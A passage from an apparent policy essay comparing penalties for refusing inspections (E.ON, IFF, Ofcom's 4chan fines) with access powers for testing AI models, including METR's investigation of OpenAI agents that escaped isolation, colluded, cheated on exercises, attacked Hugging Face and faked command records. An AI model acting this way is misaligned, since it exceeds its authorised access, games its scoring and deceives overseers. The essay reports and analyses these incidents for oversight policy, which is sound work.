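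The EU's General Court upheld the fine in December 2010. It held that the Commission had to prove that someone had broken the seal, but not that anyone had entered the room or touched a document, because once a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer rule out interference while they were away. The court also held that E.ON had to make sure nobody tampered with the seal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed a further appeal in November 2012.

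The Commission's inquiry into E.ON's conduct in the electricity market ended in November 2008 without a finding that the company had broken competition law. The Commission closed the case after E.ON gave binding promises to sell power stations and its high-voltage network. The €38 million fine still stood, which makes this a clear example of a company being fined for making an inquiry less reliable, whatever the inquiry's outcome.

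E.ON may have paid €38 million for damage done by a cleaner whose cleaning fluid loosened the seal's film. The courts still held the company responsible because it controlled the building and could have guarded the door. I think most people would accept that for a large company that knew what the seal was for, though they might not accept it for a driver.

The second decision concerned International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings. The Commission suspected a cartel among fragrance companies and inspected IFF in March 2023. A senior employee who knew the inspection was under way deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, and the inspectors discovered the deletion.

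In June 2024 the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million. It considered 0.3% of turnover appropriate, but halved that to 0.15% because IFF had co-operated once the deletion came to light and had accepted liability. IFF does not appear to have appealed. The company was liable for the act of a single employee, which gives other companies a reason to tell staff not to touch their phones when inspectors arrive.

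### Ofcom's questions to 4chan

4chan is a US-based message board where anonymous users post text and images. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to foreign websites that have links with the United Kingdom. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) explains why Ofcom thought 4chan had such links. Data from a web analytics firm put the site's British audience at between 265,000 and 360,000 users a month, and 4chan told advertisers that 7% of its users were British, the largest group after Americans.

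The Act requires such sites to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to keep a written record. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom emailed 4chan a legally binding notice asking for that record by 29 April. Ofcom used the three addresses on the site's contact page and got no reply. On 16 June it sent a second notice, asking for the company's worldwide revenue. In July it tried 4chan's registered agent in Delaware, which confirmed that it had forwarded the correspondence, but 4chan still didn't answer.

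Ofcom reasoned that failing to answer a regulator is inherently serious because it materially hinders the regulator's work. It did not have to find any illegal posts to identify harm, because the harm was that it could not assess what 4chan was doing, if anything, to protect users.

Ofcom's second notice sought 4chan's revenue figure so that it could set a suitable penalty. Without the figure, Ofcom could not take 4chan's finances into account. The legal maximum was £18 million or 10% of the company's relevant worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to the two notices, plus £100 a day if it still did not respond, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). The file-sharing service Im.ge received the same fixed fine, although it had only 855 British users a month,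 according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*.

Ofcom capped the daily penalty at 60 days, which it considered proportionate. 4chan did not respond during that period, and the penalty reached its £6,000 limit, as Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms. From 13 December 2025, 4chan faced no further daily penalty for failing to respond.

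In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000, this time for breaking the Act's safety rules. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* divides the total into £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for gaps in the terms of service. Ofcom established these breaches without 4chan's help, presumably because anyone can visit the site and read its terms. But an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model that its developer refuses to share.

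### What happened to the fines

4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded to the March fine with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster. City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* reports that the site had not paid its earlier fines and did not intend to comply. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) states that the law prevented the regulator from disclosing how much 4chan had paid. It also states that Ofcom held no risk assessment or strategy document about collecting penalties from foreign companies without British assets, but did hold legal advice on enforceability, which it kept confidential. Ofcom later renewed its demand for the £520,000 and received another hamster picture, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

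In August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, D.C. *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void And Will Make Excellent Hamster* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten, reports that they argued Ofcom should have served its notices through the legal assistance treaty between the US and the UK, not by email, and that its demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech.

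Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' lawsuit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Ofcom had immunity because it is part of a foreign state (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The judge said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom" (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*). They could still defend themselves in those courts if Ofcom ever tried to collect penalties from them.

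That shield may be strong. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments. Byrne represents 4chan and emphasizes these passages, which were not needed to decide the case and so do not bind later courts. But the second remark is a problem for any refusal offence, because a fine for ignoring a regulator is penal almost by definition. It may therefore be uncollectable abroad even when it raises no question of free speech.

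On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued since March 2025. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. The count of eleven seems inconsistent with Ofcom's statement in March that it had already issued 16 fines to six companies, but the report may have counted several fines against one company as one.

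### Companies with something to lose in Britain

Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about content moderation in court. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that they lost because they failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. All three have staff and advertisers in Britain, so simply dismissing the demands would not have been sensible.

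In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. The site introduced age checks, but it's impossible to tell how much the £30,000 fine contributed to that, because the other fine was more than 20 times as large.

Some smaller sites blocked British visitors instead of adopting safety measures. Four file-sharing services did so, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*. Another company, Itai Tech, did the same soon after Ofcom opened an investigation, and this seems to have reduced its fine.

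A leading AI developer with a London office and thousands of British business customers would be in a position much closer to Meta's than to 4chan's. A small developer with no office, bank account or customers in Britain could ignore a British access duty as 4chan has ignored Ofcom. The 4chan case shows that a fine is hard to enforce against a company with no assets or business within the regulator's reach, but not that refusal penalties fail against foreign companies in general.

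### How the three rules differ

| | US drug inspections | EU competition inspections | Ofcom information notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Delaying, denying, limiting or refusing an inspection | Specific acts, such as breaking a seal or producing incomplete records | Not answering a notice properly by its deadline |
| Mental element | None in the text of the rule, but FDA considers reasonable explanations | Intention or negligence | None needed for the breach; deliberate or reckless conduct can increase the fine |
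| Sanction | Nobody may lawfully sell the product | Up to 1% of turnover | Up to £18 million or 10% of relevant revenue |
| Outcome | FDA barred most of the Wockhardt plant's products, partly for other reasons | Courts upheld E.ON's fine; IFF accepted liability | 4chan did not answer the notices |

None of the three regimes requires proof that the company meant to hide something. This matters because intent is hard to prove in a company where one person deletes the file, another approves the delay and a third signs the letter. Companies that make honest mistakes are protected instead by the FDA's allowance for reasonable explanations or by lower fines.

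The previous section's formula for when refusing is advantageous, R < (p − q)F, also applies to companies. Here R is the penalty for obstruction and F is the penalty for the violation under investigation.

The EU's ceilings make R small. The maximum fine for a cartel is 10% of turnover, ten times the maximum for obstruction. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion holds messages that would raise its chance of a maximum cartel fine from 30% to 60%. Deleting them saves the company €300 million on average and costs it at most €100 million, even if the inspectors are certain to notice. The Commission can also increase the cartel fine for obstruction, as it did in 2007 when it added 30% to Sony's fine in a case about professional videotapes, but only if enough evidence survives to prove the cartel. Article 101 of the EU AI Act instead sets the same ceiling for refusing access to a model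 as for breaking the Act's other rules on such models.

Ofcom fined 4chan £26,000 for failing to respond to it and £520,000, twenty times as much, for safety failures. The maximum fine is the same for both kinds of breach.

The American rule comes closest to making the penalty for refusing an inspection (R) equal to the penalty for what the inspector would have found (F). The law treats a factory's drugs as adulterated if the factory turns an inspector away, just as it does if the inspector finds filth. Refusing therefore gains the factory very little, however bad the conditions inside. The two penalties aren't exactly equal, because filthy drugs can also lead to recalls and lawsuits from patients, and the FDA still has to decide to act.

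### Losing the market

Another advantage of product bans over fines is that a state can enforce them without going to a foreign court, such as one in the United States or India. The FDA stops drugs at the border. Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, or to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving it.

How much a company fears being shut out of a market depends on what that market is worth to it. The United States is the most profitable market for many drug makers. 4chan says 7% of its users are in Britain, and Byrne writes that his client has already accounted for a block. He adds that users could get around one with a virtual private network, which disguises their location.

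A ban can also harm patients who depend on the drug, and the FDA has sometimes exempted particular medicines from import bans to avoid shortages. A company whose product is hard to replace can reasonably guess that the regulator will hesitate to ban it. A government that relied on a particular AI model in its hospitals and tax offices would also hesitate to ban that model.

A market ban is also a much weaker safeguard for AI than for drugs. When a factory loses the American market, its untested pills no longer reach American patients, which removes most of the danger even without an inspection. An AI developer that withdraws from Britain may still sell its model elsewhere, and a criminal in another country can use it to attack a British power grid. The British government would not know what the model can do. The threat of a ban would work if the developer wanted to stay in Britain.

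### Evidence that these penalties deter

There is little evidence on whether the penalty for obstructing FDA inspections, introduced in 2012, reduced obstruction. Redica's *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008*, a page by a company that sells inspection data, says that FDA cited firms for delaying inspections both before and after its first guidance in 2014, so the rule did not end the practice. Testing whether the rule reduced it would require the share of inspections that factories obstructed before and after 2012. The comparison would also have to account for FDA's investigators having more reason to record obstruction once it carried a penalty.

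The Commission has issued only a handful of obstruction fines under Regulation 1/2003. The E.ON fine may have deterred companies from obstructing inspections, or companies may be deleting messages more carefully than IFF's employee did. The number of fines can't distinguish between these explanations, because it excludes obstruction the Commission never discovers.

The best figure on refusals of Ofcom's demands comes from Byrne, an opponent of the regulator, who says that it sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If that is right, most of the platforms did not openly defy Ofcom, even though it probably could not have collected a fine from many of them. But Byrne is campaigning for a law against foreign censorship, which gives him a reason to make Ofcom's reach look large. Platforms that did not refuse may also have replied late, incompletely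 or not at all.

Ofcom presumably knows how many notices it has sent, how many companies answered on time, and which of those companies had offices or assets in Britain. If it published those figures for the months before and after the first 4chan fine, they would be a better test of deterrence than the total value of fines, most of which are unpaid.

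## Access by agreement: government testing and the Hugging Face investigation

Britain cannot fine an AI developer for refusing to let the government test a frontier model, although it can fine an anonymous message board for not answering an official email. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) and the equivalent body in the United States test models by agreement with developers, as did the outside investigators who looked into a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

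### Britain's pledges and tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, backed government testing of new models before release. Sunak set up AISI, at first called the AI Safety Institute, to run the tests. The pledges did not specify a number of days, or whether "access" meant the finished product or a version without safeguards.

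Most of the companies had not delivered by April 2024, according to Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024). OpenAI and Meta were preparing new releases without having let AISI test them, and Google DeepMind was the only big developer that had allowed some form of pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

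No company had broken a law. It is unclear whether any had broken its promise, because nobody had written down what keeping it would involve. The FDA's list of what counts as obstructing an inspection is meant to prevent this kind of dispute.

Access improved later in 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By 2026 AISI had also tested an OpenAI model before release with the filters that block hacking requests switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with only the customer version, which refuses advanced hacking requests, would probably have missed this behaviour.

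AISI reported the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI had begun releasing the model. AISI had no power to delay the release. It still has no statutory power to demand access to a model, and a developer that refused access would commit no offence. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), published in September, lists no such bill.

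### American agreements and the June 2026 order

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

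OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part, although the five it counts do not include Meta.

Forty evaluations is a substantial number, but NIST doesn't say how many models the same companies released without a test, how long each test lasted, or whether any company refused a request. NIST's word "frequently" also implies that CAISI sometimes gets only the version with its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues place a version without safeguards in the lowest level of access. NIST's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning or model internals.

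CAISI's position is insecure. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but as of May none had passed. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement during that dispute, according to Tom's Hardware. A company in that position might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary test.

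The day before the May announcement, news reports suggested that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. President Trump chose a voluntary scheme. He signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies.
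2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
3. Developers and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

The same section rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

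The draft that Trump was due to sign in May allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) links the postponement to concerns about overregulation.

Both the 30 and the 90 are maximums, so a developer that handed over its model for two days would still be taking part. The order's maximum of 30 calendar days contains about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend even for basic black-box testing.

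### A framework that nobody has published

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September.

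The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last answer could decide whether AISI keeps its access to American models.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In July, Hess (2026) had already asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether it was truly voluntary. If the arrangement isn't voluntary, the framework's secrecy is a serious defect. The Canadian judges in *Breault* insisted that a driver must be able to tell on the spot whether refusing is a crime. The developers who met White House officials in August presumably know what they are expected to do under the framework, but nobody else can tell whether a company that declines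 a test is breaking a commitment or doing something the order allows.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets on its website. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

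METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to faulty exercises. Perhaps 30–40% of the ExploitGym targets were impossible to break into as intended, so agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims.

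### METR's terms of access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use the investigation, which they describe as the only external one, to show how little authority outside auditors have. METR's account confirms each restriction they list and adds important details.

| Restriction listed by Goyal and colleagues | METR's account |
|---|---|
| Three researchers | Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, on contract to METR |
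| Six days at OpenAI's offices | The plan was for two days; OpenAI then invited the team back for two more visits |
| Seven agreed questions | Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations; OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself contributed |
| No queries to the main model | The team could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents; OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either |
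| OpenAI's right to redact | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a high-level account of the scope and terms |

METR says it significantly expanded and revised its findings after each return visit. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) per minute. METR estimates that the agents in its final dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

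OpenAI didn't have to do any of this. If it had kept to the original two days, the public account would have relied on a sample chosen by the company under investigation. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which few outside evaluators could have afforded.

On 28 July, just before the investigation, METR published a proposal on AI incidents. According to The Decoder, it called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. METR also wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, but the terms it accepted on 29 July did not include the main model.

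### What METR could not establish

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also did not cover whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

The seven questions also left out three that METR had put in its own proposal:

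- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would need to know about all three.

The cut-off date weakened one of the answers METR did give. METR had agreed to examine whether the agents hid their actions, and it found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small experiments. But OpenAI has said that agents had gained administrator access to a system running the software store by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR had no transcripts from those last days. It thought it unlikely that agents had altered the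 board's contents, but could not rule it out.

Without the main model, METR couldn't run the obvious experiments, such as giving the model a solvable exercise to see whether it still cheated. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had broken into another company, but it also removed the best way to find out why the model did it. A law on access would have to specify whether developers must keep such a model available for controlled tests.

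The size of the incident also limited the investigation. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. Its analysis tended to favor the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. More time might have reduced this problem, but a legal power to enter OpenAI's offices would not have solved it.

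### Redaction and self-restraint

METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. However, OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version METR gave OpenAI had more than 100. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

A footnote to the report is more worrying than the redactions. In it, METR writes that it was aware during the investigation that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims and deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't see which sentences it softened or left out.

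People discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much all this mattered. One commenter argued that no other industry would call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if companies would not grant it. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return when its data proved inadequate. These points are compatible, because OpenAI was generous but METR could not have insisted on access if OpenAI had refused.

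No law required OpenAI to give anyone access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier models. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the laws of Illinois and New York are unlikely to compel answers either, so what the public learns depends on what OpenAI chooses to disclose.

### Embedded evaluators

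On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

By December both companies had taken real steps, Anthropic with Accenture and METR, and OpenAI with its four assessors. An evaluator who already has on-site and system access doesn't have to negotiate entry after each incident, which should help with the problem of two-day visits. The developer can still control what information the evaluator releases, as Anthropic did the month after the pledge, when it redacted METR's October assessment.

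Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to a large group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. To test how much deep access helps, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's internals the auditor saw, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

In one experiment, the auditor had to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people, and extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. In another, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query honestly or passed off the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. The audited models in that second experiment were 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

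If it does carry over, evaluators can use it to decide when to compromise. Extra queries are a reasonable substitute for access to the model's internals in a fairness audit, but a poor one when the evaluator suspects the developer of faking results. A developer that is faking results is also the least likely to agree to show its model's internals.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

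The most visible step since then has been Trump's choice of Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", reported in Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The Accord itself would give Clayton no penalty to impose on a signatory that hired an auditor and then withheld the important model from it.

### Researchers with ordinary accounts

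Many academics, journalists and artists test released models through ordinary customer accounts. A safety test may involve trying to get around a model's safeguards, but developers' terms of service often forbid this, and a developer can suspend anyone who does it. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) describes how the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film stills.

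*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers commit to both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, they would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers could have universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend.

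Developers reasonably worry that a criminal trying to get around the safety filters could claim to be a researcher, because both enter much the same prompts. Vetting deals with part of the problem, but a developer that does its own vetting can exclude its critics.

A voluntary safe harbour would also last only as long as the company wanted it to. Changing copyright law would not be enough to protect researchers either. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. A statute could instead forbid developers from suspending accounts for good-faith testing. This would impose much less on developers than an access duty, since they would not have to hand anything over, but it would not help evaluators test unreleased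 models.

### The case for keeping access voluntary

Voluntary access can be very fast. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI and had a team in its offices that evening, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, Ofcom took six months to go from its first notice to its first fine against 4chan, and it never received the risk assessment. But OpenAI was responding to a public scandal and had reason to want an outside opinion quickly. AISI relied on goodwill without a scandal, and ten months after Sunak's announcement, Politico reported that most companies had not delivered.

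A developer may also trust an evaluator it has chosen with access that it would fight in court to deny a regulator. For example, CAISI and AISI have both tested models with safeguards removed or switched off, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters so that METR could analyse the attack. But this trust depends on people and politics, as Burns's four days at CAISI suggest.

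The argument that voluntary access encourages candour is the hardest to test, because METR cannot measure what it wasn't told. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR in some depth, and METR found them forthcoming. If OpenAI had faced a fine for what they revealed, its lawyers would probably have sat in on every conversation. But METR's footnote suggests that voluntary access can also make evaluators less candid, because an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

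The formula for drivers who refuse a breath test helps to explain this record. Suppose an evaluation brings the developer a benefit B, such as good publicity or early warning of a fault. With probability p it finds a serious problem, which costs the developer F in delays and lost sales. If refusing costs nothing, the developer agrees only when

B > pF

With B = 10 and F = 100, the developer agrees to testing if the chance of a bad result is below 10%. A developer that privately estimates the chance at 40% refuses, even though its model most needs testing.

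Developers, unlike drivers, can also agree to the evaluation but narrow it, excluding certain dates, questions or model versions until the chance of a bad result falls from 40% to 5%. They can then truthfully announce that outsiders have tested the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI reasoned this way in July, and it widened METR's access twice when it could have refused.

With a penalty R for refusing, the condition would become B + R > pF. In the example, any penalty above 30 would make the worried developer agree to a full test. The developer would still prefer a narrow test, so the penalty would achieve little unless the law also let the evaluator decide what the test covers.

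## The EU AI Act's power to evaluate general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to let it test the model, and to fine a developer that refuses. This power, which Britain's AISI lacks, comes from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that the Commission enforces against such developers through its AI Office. By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of written questions but had not announced any demands for access.

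The Act calls developers "providers", and it calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models normally exceed.

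### Written questions first

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act already requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to check compliance. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

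These paper requests matter for testing because one of the two grounds for an evaluation depends on them.

### An evaluation step by step

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer whose model might help someone plan attacks on power grids, sells that model in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, an evaluation would go like this:

1. The AI Office needs a ground. It may test the model to check whether Larkfield complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. Alternatively, it may test a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.
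2. The Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 does not give the Board a veto.
3. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Larkfield about its internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. It can skip this step.
4. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf.
5. The Commission requests access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request has to give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and it has to state the fines for failing to provide access.
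6. Larkfield must provide the access. If it fails to, the Commission can fine it.

The second ground is much wider than the first. The words "in particular" mean that an alert from the panel is the typical trigger but not a requirement, so the Office does not have to suspect Larkfield of breaking a rule or ask for its documents first. For a model without systemic risk, the Office can run tests only after finding the developer's documents insufficient.

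A request for access to a model must state the fines for refusing, so a developer can't later claim it thought the test was optional. British police give a similar warning before the second breath test.

### How deep the access can go

Article 92 alone would allow a very weak test, because an API connection could provide only the customer version of the model, with its reasoning hidden and a low cap on queries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, deals with most of this problem.

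Under the Regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the time limit. It can also set minimum connection speeds. The access may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while using the model. It may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have, but is not limited to that.

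As written, this goes beyond both the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues describe and Apollo's proposal, which would have given outside testers the same access as the developer's internal ones. But the access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission wants to know whether a chatbot will write phishing emails, it might struggle to justify asking for the weights. It would have a better case if it suspected the developer of faking results, since that is where Goyal and colleagues found access to the internals decisive.

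The provider must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to disable any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model. A developer that can read an evaluator's prompts learns which dangers the evaluator is testing for, and could quietly fix those particular answers before the test ends. But a developer would also use the logs to notice someone stealing the model through the evaluator's account, so the Regulation allows logging to be disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

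These rules cover all four of the ways in which Larkfield could defeat a test, though not equally well.

| What Larkfield does | Rule that applies | Where the rule is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | Article 92 obliges it to provide access | The Article gives the Commission no power to enter its offices and take the model |
| Spends seven weeks negotiating a confidentiality agreement | Access must come "without undue delay" and within the deadline | Larkfield can ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline passes |
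| Offers only the customer version, with hidden reasoning and 200 queries a day | Constraints must not materially impede the evaluation | Larkfield can dispute what counts as material |
| Supplies an older, weaker checkpoint under the new model's name | It has not given access to the model concerned | Somebody has to notice |

The seven weeks of negotiation would be particularly hard to defend. The Regulation already binds the Commission's experts to confidentiality, so Larkfield would not need a private agreement with them. Larkfield could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but a challenge does not normally suspend such a decision.

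Neither Article 92 nor the Regulation requires a developer to keep a model in working order in case the Commission asks for it. If the Commission had asked in September for the model that OpenAI deactivated as a precaution after the Hugging Face attack, it would have had to persuade OpenAI to restore the model or argue that deactivating it was a failure to provide access.

### Choosing the experts

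When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider their earlier work for the Commission, and any contracts they had with the provider under test or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and commit to proper security.

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an evaluator. This flexibility is probably useful, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working with developers. A strict 12-month rule would exclude METR, which has signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI and has staff in Anthropic's offices. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would have a far weaker claim to independence than METR, and the Commission's criteria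 at least give officials a reason to treat the two differently.

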